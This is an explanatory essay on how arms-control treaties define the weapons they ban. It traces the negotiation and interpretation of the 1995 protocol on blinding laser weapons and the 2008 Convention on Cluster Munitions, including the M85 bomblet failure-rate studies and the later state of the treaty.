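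Parks also took the failure of earlier Swedish proposals as a sign that states accepted the weapon, since nobody would need a new rule against something already illegal. This argument is weak, because states often write down rules they already regard as binding. The answer to the tank example is that an army may not aim at civilians, but it may attack a military target near them and harm some by accident. Doswald-Beck draws the same distinction between aiming at eyes and harming them by accident. On humaneness, Peters, who attended the Vienna conference for the campaign group Human Rights Watch, points out that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of their casualties. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but blinded soldiers never do. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) adds that troops would probably go on to shoot the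 people they had blinded.

Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts, including eye specialists, psychiatrists, laser engineers and lawyers. One meeting compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban kept saying that blindness was better than death. Officials from 22 countries, 37 in all, attended the last meeting in April 1991 in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding lasers, but the great majority wanted a new protocol to the CCW.

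The ICRC eventually said publicly that blinding as a method of warfare was already illegal. Carnahan (1996), a former US Air Force lawyer, disagreed in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*. He argued that suffering is "unnecessary" only in relation to the military advantage it brings, however terrible the wound. Nobody settled this argument, but a treaty made it less pressing.

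The ICRC also needed a label that would interest people outside the expert meetings. In 1994 it published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover. The title named the weapons for the injury they caused and linked an unfamiliar device to gas, which the public already hated. Manufacturers chose names that didn't mention blinding. The Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in 1995, and the American firm Lockheed Sanders was about to produce the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). According to US Army figures, the LCMS could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet.

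### From the January draft to the October text

In January 1995 the government experts preparing for the Vienna conference discussed a draft from their chairman. Twenty-five countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for the "legitimate use of laser technology on the battlefield" would outweigh any humanitarian benefit, as Arkin (1995) reports in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In February President Bill Clinton told members of Congress that the subject would distract negotiators from landmines. Since the conference was likely to decide by consensus, American opposition could have blocked the protocol.

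In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and at the end of July 51 members of Congress asked the defence secretary, William Perry, to prohibit deliberate blinding. On 1 September Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations for a ban. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The ban may therefore have succeeded because armies could do without the weapon.

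Perry reversed course three weeks before the Vienna conference opened, and the wording of his new policy became the core of the treaty's definition. The text also changed in several other ways between January and October.

| Subject | Draft of January 1995 | Protocol IV, October 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons banned | Those "primarily designed to blind" | Those "specifically designed" to blind permanently, even if they have other combat functions |
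| Eyes protected | Not specified | "Unenhanced vision" only |
| Use of other lasers to blind | Forbidden "as a method of warfare" | States must take "all feasible precautions" against it |
| Incidental blinding | Exempt | Exempt, "including laser systems used against optical equipment" |
| Production | Ban proposed, not agreed | No ban |
| Transfer | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Meaning of "permanent blindness" | Undefined | A description and an eyesight threshold |

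The rule on other lasers caused the most disagreement. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. The British delegation said its forces would have to restrict their use of ordinary lasers, making other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that governments should worry about potential victims rather than potential defendants, and proposed a ban on ordering soldiers to blind people. China objected that this would not cover soldiers who did so on their own initiative. After an informal meeting on the evening of 3 October, a new text required states to take precautions but placed no explicit prohibition on soldiers.

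The changed wording met the concern about legitimate lasers that Matheson had raised in January. It settled how much the United States would accept, but it cannot be why Washington agreed to negotiate, because Perry had already changed the policy. Other governments also got some of what they wanted, including Austria, which secured the ban on transfers despite doubts that there was time to negotiate one.

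### Reading the definition

The first article of the CCW Review Conference's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) defines the weapons it covers by their purpose. They are lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, whether blinding is their "sole combat function" or "one of their combat functions". The wording about combat functions was added because delegations disagreed about what "specifically" meant. France took it to mean "exclusively", Britain preferred "primarily", and the American delegation said it would cover a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions. The ICRC's delegate urged the delegations to write the American meaning into the text, and they did.

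The extra words mattered for the LCMS. In 1994, Army lawyers argued that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not cover the weapon, because its primary effect was to disrupt optical devices and its effect on people was "ancillary". The same argument would have exempted it from a ban on weapons designed "primarily" to blind. Under the final text, the Army would have had to show that blinding people was not one of the weapon's combat functions.

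The phrase "unenhanced vision" narrows the ban. It means the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, so it leaves out people looking through binoculars or gunsights. The American delegation explained that it had included the term to exclude systems for countering optics. Human Rights Watch had already objected to the phrase when it appeared in Perry's policy, because it seemed to protect every existing American programme.

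Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an "irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision" that is seriously disabling and has no prospect of recovery. It defines serious disability as eyesight worse than 20/200 on the Snellen eye-chart scale. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 200. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have required a worse injury to meet the definition.

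John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, told delegates that both numbers were the wrong measure. Eye charts measure blur, which suits cataracts, but a laser destroys patches of the retina. He recommended describing what the victim could no longer do. A few delegations insisted on a figure so that they could tell whether someone had violated the protocol, and one said its weapons designers needed it. The compromise includes both a description and a figure. The figure ignores the field of vision, and it applies to sight with both eyes together, so a soldier who lost one eye and saw well with the other would not meet it.

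The protocol's third article exempts blinding as an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military lasers. The protocol doesn't ban production. Ten states wanted it to, but four opposed this, partly because a production ban would have required inspections. The protocol also doesn't specify which wars it covers. Negotiators intended it to apply to civil wars as well, but they expected to copy the wording from revised landmine rules, and the landmine talks broke down.

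Less than three weeks after the definition was adopted, American lawyers proposed a narrow reading of it. In a preliminary analysis dated 1 November 1995, Parks wrote that states had meant to prohibit only mass blinding and had not concluded that using a laser to blind an individual enemy soldier was illegal. Two members of Congress protested that this interpretation would make the protocol meaningless. Perry rejected it in May 1996 and said that the Pentagon did not intend to pay for weapons it could not use.

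### Five devices under the same definition

Norinco's disturber is the clearest example of a prohibited weapon. According to its sales leaflet, a major application was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, especially those aiming through optical instruments. Blinding was therefore one of its advertised combat functions, so a party to the protocol could neither use nor sell it, but could still build and stockpile it. It would have been much harder to argue that the same device was prohibited if the leaflet had mentioned only cameras and sensors.

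A rangefinder falls outside the first article because its purpose is to measure distance. If it accidentally blinds someone, the third article exempts this from the ban, although the state still has to train its troops and take other practical precautions, such as buying rangefinders that work at safer wavelengths. Deliberate misuse is harder to classify because the final text has no explicit rule against it. The January draft would have forbidden soldiers to aim a rangefinder at an enemy's eyes to blind him. Without that rule, Doswald-Beck infers from the duty of precaution that commanders may not order such use.

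A laser that burns out the sensor of a camera with a remote screen damages equipment, because no eye is directly behind the lens. The exemption for incidental blinding covers any bystander the beam happens to blind. With binoculars, the beam passes through without damaging them, and the lenses concentrate it on the user's retina. Doswald-Beck and Peters both argue that this injury can't be called incidental. They are probably right, but the first article bans only weapons designed to blind unenhanced vision, so a laser designed to blind only people looking through sights would still be allowed under it. However, the anti-sensor lasers of the 1990s could also blind the naked eye at several hundred metres or more, so the dispute would be over whether their designers had intended that.

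The LCMS might have survived such a dispute. The Army had signed a $16.8 million contract for the first 50 weapons and 25 training units on 31 August 1995, the day before Perry's announcement. But the Pentagon cancelled the programme on 5 October, as negotiators in Vienna were finishing the text. Doswald-Beck took this as a sign that states were following the protocol's general aim rather than its wording.

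A dazzler uses bright light to blind a person temporarily. The ban permits dazzlers because it covers only permanent blindness, but Doswald-Beck notes that any laser that blinds temporarily at one range will blind permanently at a shorter one. Because of this, Carnahan feared that a ban on blinding "as a method of warfare" could cover all dazzling, and that any captured soldier with a portable laser would fall under suspicion.

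The 1995 protocol bans laser weapons based on what they were designed to do. Engineers have since made that purpose easier to see by adding features that a weapon meant to blind would not need. According to *Laser blinding weapons*, a reference page on laser safety, the manufacturer B.E. Meyers announced in 2018 that the US Marine Corps would buy 1,653 dazzlers with a rangefinder and sensors that lower the power when someone is close.

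High-energy lasers are the most powerful of the five devices and among the easiest to classify. A beam that can burn through a drone could also destroy an eye, but its designers built it to destroy drones. A limit on power would have banned these drone defences and allowed many of the weapons that worried the ICRC, because a low-energy laser is enough to blind. Under the actual text, armies may use high-energy lasers as long as they take feasible precautions to protect people's eyes.

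### What armed forces have fielded

Doswald-Beck called Protocol IV the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. That may be wrong, because a 1997 CIA document quoted in *Laser blinding weapons* reports that Iraqi lasers caused more than 4,000 eye casualties among Iranian soldiers in the war of 1980 to 1988. The CIA thought this indicated that Iraq had used some of the lasers to injure eyes.

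The lasers that armed forces have publicised in 2025 and 2026 are mostly meant for drones, missiles and sensors. Israel's forces received a high-energy laser called Iron Beam in December 2025. In September 2026, the US Army awarded AeroVironment $464.8 million for dozens of 30-kilowatt lasers, which the company described as the country's first production contract for directed energy weapons. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*, reports that the company puts the cost at under $5 a shot, which appeals to an army that has been firing expensive missiles at cheap Iranian drones. Some American warships carry ODIN, a laser that dazzles optical sensors. Keller (2026), in *The US Navy is full speed ahead on building a laser fleet*, expects more powerful ship lasers to take years because existing destroyers lack the electrical power.

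The Army is also spending $4.8 billion on lasers to protect its helicopters from missiles, as Nieberg (2026) reports in *Army pays nearly $5 billion for massive defensive upgrade to helicopter fleet*. In 1995, Human Rights Watch listed an earlier Army laser of this type among systems whose danger to eyesight was unclear. Judged by their declared purposes, all these weapons fall outside the protocol's first article.

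American forces have already used the drone-killing lasers at the Mexican border, shooting down 11 drones in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*. Earlier in 2026, border officers had fired one at an object near El Paso by mistake, and the aviation authority closed the airspace. The authority dropped its objections after joint tests in New Mexico. It was concerned about the safety of airliners rather than compliance with Protocol IV, but the tests resemble the "practical measures" that the protocol requires when states use lasers in war.

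### Two other purpose tests: gas shells and landmines

In 1899, states at The Hague adopted a gas declaration that also had a purpose test. Its parties agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, so a shell with a second function was arguably legal. In October 1914, German guns near Neuve-Chapelle fired shells that combined an irritant powder with ordinary shrapnel balls.

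The more famous evasion concerned the word "projectile". On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. The purpose of the attack was clear, but the cylinders were not projectiles. Germany's defenders relied on that distinction, although a separate Hague rule already forbade poison. Britain used cylinders at Loos in September. Both sides later fired large numbers of shells filled mainly with gas, which the declaration plainly covered, so better wording alone would probably not have stopped them.

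The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dropped the terms "projectiles" and "sole object" and banned the use of poisonous gases in war, however armies delivered them. The chemical weapons treaty of 1993 made purpose matter again, but as an exemption, treating toxic chemicals as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted use.

The landmine talks that had failed in Vienna resumed in Geneva, and on 3 May 1996 the CCW's parties adopted new rules. These defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. Several governments explained that "primarily" was meant to keep anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which explode if someone tries to remove them, out of the definition. Campaigners and the ICRC feared that a producer could use the same word to defend a mine that worked against both people and vehicles, by declaring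 vehicles its main target.

The negotiators of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty removed the word "primarily". They kept the protection for anti-vehicle mines in a separate sentence, which says that an anti-handling device alone does not make a vehicle mine an anti-personnel mine. This narrower exception did what governments had meant "primarily" to do, without also exempting dual-purpose mines. Some disagreement remains about vehicle mines with tripwires or very sensitive fuses, which a person can set off by walking past.

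### When a purpose test holds

A ban based on a weapon's purpose is easiest to evade when it covers only weapons whose sole or main purpose is the forbidden one. A producer can then add an acceptable function or claim that an existing one matters more. Protocol IV avoids this problem by banning any laser that has blinding as one of its combat functions, whatever its other uses. The producer's remaining option is to deny that the laser is meant to blind at all, and whether that works depends on what outsiders can check.

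The word "designed" in the 1997 landmine treaty refers to how the fuse works, and an engineer can measure how much weight sets it off. Examining a laser reveals less about what it was designed to do. The best evidence about the laser weapons of 1995 came from Norinco's leaflet and an Army legal review that Human Rights Watch obtained under American freedom of information law. A more careful company would have written a different leaflet, a secretive government would not have released the review, and the protocol has no inspectors to look further.

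A ban based on a weapon's purpose also encourages states to change the stated purpose when a forbidden device and a permitted one share the same hardware. Gas cylinders had to be hauled into the trenches, where their function was obvious. A state with a few thousand portable anti-sensor lasers, however, could turn them on soldiers' eyes without modifying them. Article 1 of Protocol IV would not cover those lasers unless somebody could show that their designers had intended that use.

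## How did negotiators decide what counted as a cluster munition?

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosive charges, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Armies value it against spread-out targets. Riordan gives the example of an enemy airstrip, where a single large bomb leaves one crater but a cluster can damage the whole runway. Civilians may be in the area when the bomblets land, and some bomblets fail to explode and harm civilians later, when somebody disturbs them in a field or garden.

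A purpose test like the one in the 1995 laser protocol would not have worked, since nobody designs a bomblet to fail. The states that wrote the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions began with an effects test, a ban on weapons that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". They finished with a feature test based on the number of bomblets, their weight and their electronics. As a result, the convention allows a shell with two heavy bomblets that search for tanks but bans one with 49 light bomblets.

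### The Oslo Process

Proposals to ban cluster weapons had failed in the 1970s, and the CCW was making little progress when Israel fought Hezbollah in the summer of 2006. Israel fired perhaps four million bomblets into southern Lebanon, and the mine-clearance centre there thought about a quarter had failed to explode. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study of one Israeli bomblet, reports these estimates and later became the main evidence against a loose definition.

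At the CCW's review conference that November, Sweden read out a declaration by 25 states. They wanted to prohibit cluster munitions that posed serious humanitarian hazards "because they are for example unreliable and/or inaccurate". The conference adopted a weaker text that Britain had negotiated with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Under that text, experts would spend another year discussing the weapons' reliability and design.

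Norway had prepared for this. On the second-to-last day, its foreign minister announced a separate conference in Oslo, according to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history by a UN researcher who followed the talks. The head of the American delegation complained that going outside the framework was "not healthy for the CCW". British diplomats, who had spent days assembling their compromise, were also annoyed.

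At the Oslo conference in February 2007, 46 governments promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. It would stop states from using, making, stockpiling or transferring any cluster munitions that caused "unacceptable harm to civilians". Further meetings followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington before the final negotiations in Dublin. The talks became known as the Oslo Process.

Because nobody defined "unacceptable harm", both Mexico, which wanted a total ban, and Britain, which meant to keep its newer weapons, could accept the phrase and take part. When the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, accepted Norway's invitation, she wrote that she did not want a parallel track to the CCW, and underlined "not" and "parallel" in ink.

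The formula was vague, but it changed who had to make the argument. In the CCW, supporters of a ban had to persuade every government that owned the weapons. In the Oslo Process, the participants had already promised a ban. The draft treaty that went to Dublin covered every munition that releases explosive submunitions and then listed exceptions. The first was for flares and smoke, the second was for electronic effects, and the third was left blank. A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to propose wording for the third exception and explain why the weapon did no unacceptable harm. If consensus failed, the conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, so no single owner could block the text.

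In October 2007, ICRC president Jakob Kellenberger put more pressure on the owners of cluster munitions. He told diplomats that the main users had offered no "concrete historical evidence" of military results that outweighed the harm to civilians. Borrie considers this bold by the ICRC's cautious standards.

Governments that owned cluster munitions could still argue for exempting some of them, because a ban on cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm implies that some do not. Several European governments also tried to use the ICRC's phrase "inaccurate and unreliable" to defend modern bomblets. In Vienna in December 2007, the ICRC's delegation answered that virtually all cluster munitions used so far were inaccurate, unreliable or both. The governments' best candidate for an exception was the M85 bomblet.

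### What the M85 did in tests and in combat

The M85 is a 292-gram Israeli bomblet, and a 155 mm artillery shell carries 49 of them. As each one falls, a ribbon unfurls and helps to arm it, and the impact should then set it off. If it does not, a slow-burning fuse should explode the bomblet about 15 seconds after arming. Manufacturers and several governments said this self-destruct mechanism cut the failure rate below 1 percent. They proposed a treaty that would ban only bomblets without such a mechanism, or only those that failed more than 1 percent of the time.

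Norway had been persuaded too. It owned 53,000 cluster shells, 40 percent of its artillery ammunition. In 2004 it told the CCW that it had set a 1 percent limit on the failure rate for all conditions and terrain. Then the press reported that British M85s tested in Norway in 2005 had failed 2.3 percent of the time, and that an earlier test of Norway's own had given 2.04 percent. The defence minister ordered a larger trial.

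In the autumn of 2006, gunners fired 192 shells at a flat field of sand and gravel at Hjerkinn, in the Norwegian mountains. Acoustic and optical sensors recorded the time and place of every explosion. The shells carried 9,408 bomblets, and 104 of them failed.

Measuring the rate in Lebanon was harder because Israel had not released its firing records. King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, worked with colleagues from a Norwegian defence laboratory and the mine-clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid to calculate it from the debris. Each shell leaves an empty casing and a base section, so the researchers could estimate how many shells had opened over a site and multiply by 49. A clearance team then searched for duds on and below the surface. The researchers added duds that others had already removed, if they could work out where each had been.

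| M85 bomblets | Fired | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British test in Norway, 2005 | not published | not published | 2.3% |
| Norwegian test, 2006, lower firing charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norwegian test, 2006, higher firing charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, first site near Aytarun | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, second site near Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
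| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The researchers left out shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered the Lebanese figures. At Bafliyah, three of the four shells had opened too low or hit the ground intact. Counting them would have raised the rate there to 25 percent.

The sample covers three sites and at most eight shells. The team could only study places where somebody had already reported duds, so it would have missed any shell whose bomblets all exploded. At another site, a different charity estimated a dud rate of only 1.5 to 3 percent from a quick check, although it expected a full search to find more. So 10 percent is not a reliable average for the whole war, and King and colleagues do not present it as one. But this bias is too small to explain the difference from the tests. At Norway's overall test rate, the three shells that opened over the second Aytarun site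 would have left one or two duds, but searchers found 17.

The hard gravel at the Norwegian test ground made the bomblet look more reliable because hard ground sets off the impact fuse. The back-up self-destruct mechanism caused only 26 of the 9,304 explosions, and without it the failure rate would have been 1.38 percent instead of 1.11. But the ground in Lebanon was also mostly hard, and the Israeli crews were professionals under little enemy fire, so other causes must have mattered. A larger firing charge spins the shell faster, which can damage the fuses, and bomblets knock against each other as they leave the casing. The self-destruct mechanism could not correct most of these faults because it uses the same detonator as the impact fuse and works only if the bomblet has armed.

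These results weakened the case for a 1 percent rule, even among people who doubted the Lebanese figures. The same Norwegian stockpile passed at one firing charge and failed at another. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true dud rate is below 1 percent, a tester can allow at most 83 failures in 10,000 bomblets, and few armies would pay for a trial that large or publish the results. Some producers instead quoted a "hazardous dud rate", which excluded duds that had not armed and was 0.06 percent for the M85. Norwegian researchers put such duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, and 19.4 percent exploded.

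Even a true 1 percent failure rate would not have been safe, because cluster munitions release so many bomblets. In Lebanon, it would still have left about 40,000 duds. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Landmine Action suspected that producers had chosen 1 percent because it was the lowest rate they could reasonably achieve in tests.

Norwegian People's Aid was campaigning for a ban and the Norwegian government paid for the study, so neither was neutral. But Norway was giving up a large part of its own artillery ammunition, and the test data came from its army. By the Dublin conference, Norway and Austria had suspended use of their M85s. No delegation asked for a failure-rate limit in the conference's main debate on the exemption.

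### Bargaining over Article 2

The conference met in Dublin from 19 to 30 May 2008. Don MacKay, a New Zealand ambassador, was responsible for filling in the exception that had been left blank. His draft set conditions on the number of submunitions, their ability to hit a point target (a single object rather than an area), and two electronic safety features. About forty governments commented on it on the afternoon of 26 May. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) gives their positions in enough detail to compare them with the final text.

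Many governments wanted no exception. Costa Rica, Mexico, Guatemala, Honduras and Lebanon supported deleting the paragraph that would have allowed one, as did the Cluster Munition Coalition, the main campaign group. Jamaica doubted that any cluster munition caused "acceptable" harm. Laos, which still has duds from American bombing in the 1960s and 1970s, wanted specific evidence that the exempted weapons would be safe. But Lebanon said that deletion was not an absolute condition, and several others were willing to go on negotiating.

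Germany wanted to ban weapons that cover an area and permit those that attack a single target. This would allow the SMArt 155, a German shell that attacks single targets. Britain asked for precise criteria, based on whether a weapon attacks point targets or has internal guidance, because otherwise each government would decide for itself which of its weapons were legal. Canada argued that nobody could call every present or future cluster munition inherently indiscriminate.

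Norway proposed adding a minimum weight for each submunition, and France, Sweden and the ICRC supported it. The ICRC argued that limiting only the number of submunitions would invite producers to compensate in other ways. Britain already had a helicopter rocket, the CRV7, that carried nine M73 bomblets of about half a kilogram each, so a rule of "fewer than ten" would have allowed it. France gave up little by supporting a minimum weight, since its modern anti-tank shell, the BONUS, carried two heavy submunitions. But France also announced the immediate withdrawal of its M26 rockets, which made up more than 80 percent of its cluster munitions.

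The strongest objections to these numbers came from countries that made or stocked weapons the treaty could ban. Spain called the limit on submunitions arbitrary and said the draft favoured one technology over others. Slovakia objected to the insistence on "electronic" self-destruct mechanisms. King and colleagues list both as producers of cluster munitions with self-destruct mechanisms. Finland, which stocked M85s and has never joined the treaty, said that limits on number and weight ignored future technology.

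Austria and Morocco wanted a definition based on effects, which would have followed the Oslo formula more closely. Austria pointed out that the draft set abstract criteria for future weapons whose effects nobody knew, and proposed that states report on those effects. But an effects test would have brought back the dispute over measurement, whereas anyone can count and weigh submunitions before they are used in war.

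Negotiators also had a smaller argument about air defence. MacKay's draft exempted air defence systems by name, which puzzled Norway, Argentina and Panama. The ICRC thought such weapons should have to meet the ordinary criteria. The final text kept the exemption but narrowed it to munitions "designed exclusively for an air defence role". The exemption therefore depends on the weapon's purpose, and the word "exclusively" rules out a missile that could also attack ground targets.

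Some states that owned cluster munitions wanted a transition period in which they could keep using weapons the treaty banned. Germany, which led the consultations, suggested calling this "phasing out" and limiting it to exceptional circumstances such as self-defence. Opponents said it would undermine the ban.

### The final package and joint operations

The other main dispute was about fighting alongside the United States, which was not going to join the treaty. Besides banning a state's own use of cluster munitions, Article 1 says a party may not "assist, encourage or induce anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. Under Article 1 alone, a British officer in a joint headquarters might have broken the law by calling for air support if an American aircraft responded by dropping cluster bombs. Britain and other American allies said they could not sign without protection for their troops.

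On 28 May the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions, including the M85. The conference's president put together a package, and 107 states adopted the treaty on 30 May. It had no transition period, so parties had to stop using the weapons as soon as the treaty bound them, though they had eight years to destroy their stocks. The treaty kept the exception for target-seeking munitions, with Norway's weight limit. The allies got Article 21 in return for the strict definition and the immediate ban.

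Article 21 lets a party's forces take part in military cooperation and operations with states outside the treaty, even if those states might use cluster munitions. The party may not use the weapons itself or expressly request their use "where the choice of munitions used is within its exclusive control". The officer in the example may therefore ask for air support, but he may not ask for cluster bombs if the choice of weapon is his alone. The party must also try to discourage its allies from using them. Campaigners disliked the article because its wording leaves room for many kinds of involvement between taking part in an operation and controlling every munition in it.

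This bargain shows that the allies could accept a stricter definition if it came with lighter duties. Britain would probably have found it harder to sign a treaty that banned fewer weapons but made joint operations with American forces illegal.

### Five weapons against five criteria

The final definition, which the Parliament of Australia reproduces, covers a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions "each weighing less than 20 kilograms". A munition escapes under paragraph (c) only if it meets all of these conditions:

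1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it inoperable when a vital component such as a battery runs out.

The paragraph's stated purpose is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the danger from duds, but a weapon qualifies for the exclusion if it has all five features, regardless of its record in the field.

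| Weapon | Explosive submunitions | Weight of each | Finds its own target | Both electronic features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell with M85 bomblets | 49 | 0.29 kg | No | No | Banned |
| SMArt 155 shell | 2 | Over 4 kg | Yes | Yes | Exempt |
| BONUS shell | 2 | Over 4 kg | Yes | Yes | Exempt |
| CBU-97 bomb | 40 | About 3.4 kg | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| M30A1 rocket | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not a cluster munition |

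The M85 fails every test. Its self-destruct mechanism does not qualify because it uses a burning fuse, and it has no battery that could run out and leave it harmless.

The SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS are shells that each release two submunitions, which spin as they descend and use sensors to scan the ground for armoured vehicles. A submunition that finds a vehicle fires a metal slug down through its roof, and one that finds nothing should destroy itself. Parties to the treaty may own and export both shells, and Ukraine has fired both at Russian armour.

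The American CBU-97 is a closer case. The bomb releases ten canisters, and each canister throws out four small warheads called skeets, which look for vehicles with infrared sensors. It attacks much like the SMArt, but it fails the exemption's requirements on number and weight. The skeets count as the submunitions because the treaty defines an explosive submunition as one that functions by detonating an explosive charge, and the canisters only carry and launch the skeets. If the canisters counted instead, the weapon would fall outside the definition altogether, because each weighs more than 20 kilograms. The Pentagon said that the CBU-97 failed less than 1 percent of the time, but investigators found unexploded skeets in Yemen after Saudi-led attacks in 2015.

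The M30A1 is a guided rocket whose warhead bursts above the target and scatters about 182,000 tungsten fragments. The United States developed it to replace a version with 404 bomblets. The M30A1 has no submunitions, so the treaty does not cover it, although its fragments also spread over an area. It leaves no unexploded bomblets behind, but people near the target when it bursts may be no safer than they would be under bomblets.

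Each condition encouraged a different change in design. The limit on numbers favoured fewer submunitions, and the weight limit stopped producers from meeting it with a handful of small bomblets. Together these limits leave room for only a few submunitions in an artillery shell, which weighs about 45 kilograms. With so few, each has to find its target, so the third condition encouraged the use of sensors, which are expensive. The electronic conditions favoured batteries over burning fuses. A dud becomes safer when its battery runs out, even if its self-destruct mechanism has failed, whereas the M85's back-up helps only if it works. An army that found these changes too expensive could remove the submunitions, as the Americans did with their rocket.

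As Venezuela warned in Dublin, a bad weapon might still have met the criteria on paper and been allowed. So far the danger has been small, because few weapons qualify and those that do cost too much for armies to scatter in large numbers.

### The rival treaty and the American 1 percent

The CCW's members agreed in November 2007 to negotiate on cluster munitions, but nearly seven weeks of talks in 2008 produced no text. They kept trying until 2011. The last draft used date of manufacture as a test and would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones would have needed a safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism or a failure rate of no more than 1 percent. States could have delayed meeting that requirement for up to 12 years.

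The United States argued that the draft would cover the governments that owned most of the world's cluster munitions and would never join the Oslo treaty. It said the draft would immediately ban more than two million of its own munitions. Opponents replied that many of these were old weapons that armies would soon have discarded anyway. They also feared that a weaker treaty would give governments a respectable alternative to the strict one and approve the use of weapons such as the M85. On 25 November 2011, the last day of the review conference, fifty states declared that there was no consensus, and the draft failed under the same rule that had protected owners of cluster munitions in 2006.

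The United States set its own standard in June 2008, three weeks after Dublin. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions whose submunitions, "after arming", left no more than 1 percent unexploded. The words "after arming" make a large difference. Of the 104 M85 duds in the Norwegian trial, 95 had never armed, so counting only bomblets that armed cuts the failure rate from 1.11 percent to about 0.1 percent. On those test results the M85 would have easily met the American standard, even though it fails all five of the treaty's conditions. The CBU-97 also met the American standard, according to the Pentagon, but it fails the treaty's.

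The 2008 policy encouraged the Pentagon to replace the bomblets in its guided rocket, but the Pentagon did not replace its artillery shells by the 2018 deadline. In November 2017 it dropped that deadline and let commanders approve the older weapons until it had enough better ones. It could easily withdraw its own rule because it needed no other government's consent.

### Where the treaty stands

The convention came into force in August 2010. It has 112 parties, and another 12 states have signed but not ratified it, according to the annual monitoring findings published by Mines Action Canada (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts both groups together as 124 members. The parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. The monitors have not confirmed any use, production or transfer by a state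 after joining.

Russia and Ukraine, neither of which is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, have both used cluster munitions in the war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In July 2023 President Joe Biden agreed to send Ukraine American artillery shells with M42 and M46 bomblets, which have no self-destruct mechanism. He had to waive a law against exporting cluster munitions that fail more than 1 percent of the time. The Pentagon put the failure rate of these shells at no more than 2.35 percent, but that figure came from tests, and experience with the M85 gives good reason to doubt it. Østern recalls in *M85 study revisited* that when the Oslo Process began, no government was really trying to defend bomblets of this type.

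Lithuania withdrew on 6 March 2025. A July review paper for the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) describes this as the first withdrawal from any humanitarian treaty that bans a whole class of weapons. In its notice, Lithuania said that better technology, including self-destruct features, had reduced the danger to civilians, which was essentially the argument made for the M85 in 2007. Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study in reply, and its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) says that no new cluster munition on the market or in development changes the study's conclusions. The charity has campaigned against the weapon for two decades, but the treaty's wording also counts against Lithuania's explanation. Lithuania could have bought the SMArt or the BONUS without leaving, so withdrawal was useful only for weapons that fail at least one of the five conditions.

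Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Thailand used the weapons against Cambodia that year, Iran fired them at Israel in 2026, and Myanmar has continued to use them. Monitors could not establish who used them in May 2026 in Mali, a party to the treaty banning them. Eighteen countries, all outside the treaty, still produce them or reserve the right to.

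The American position has hardened since the Ukraine transfers. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, five years after announcing that its last known producer had stopped. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the United States for the first time voted against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the convention. Russia was the only other country to vote against it. Of the 138 states that voted in favour, 25 have not joined the convention.

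Russia has also used North Korean cluster munitions in attacks on Ukraine. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it planned to send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye, using Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria is a party to the treaty, which forbids it to transfer the weapons "directly or indirectly" or to assist anyone who does. Article 21 protects military cooperation with states outside the treaty, but it would have to be read very broadly to cover a private company's part in an arms delivery.

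## Why is the definition of an autonomous weapon still in dispute?

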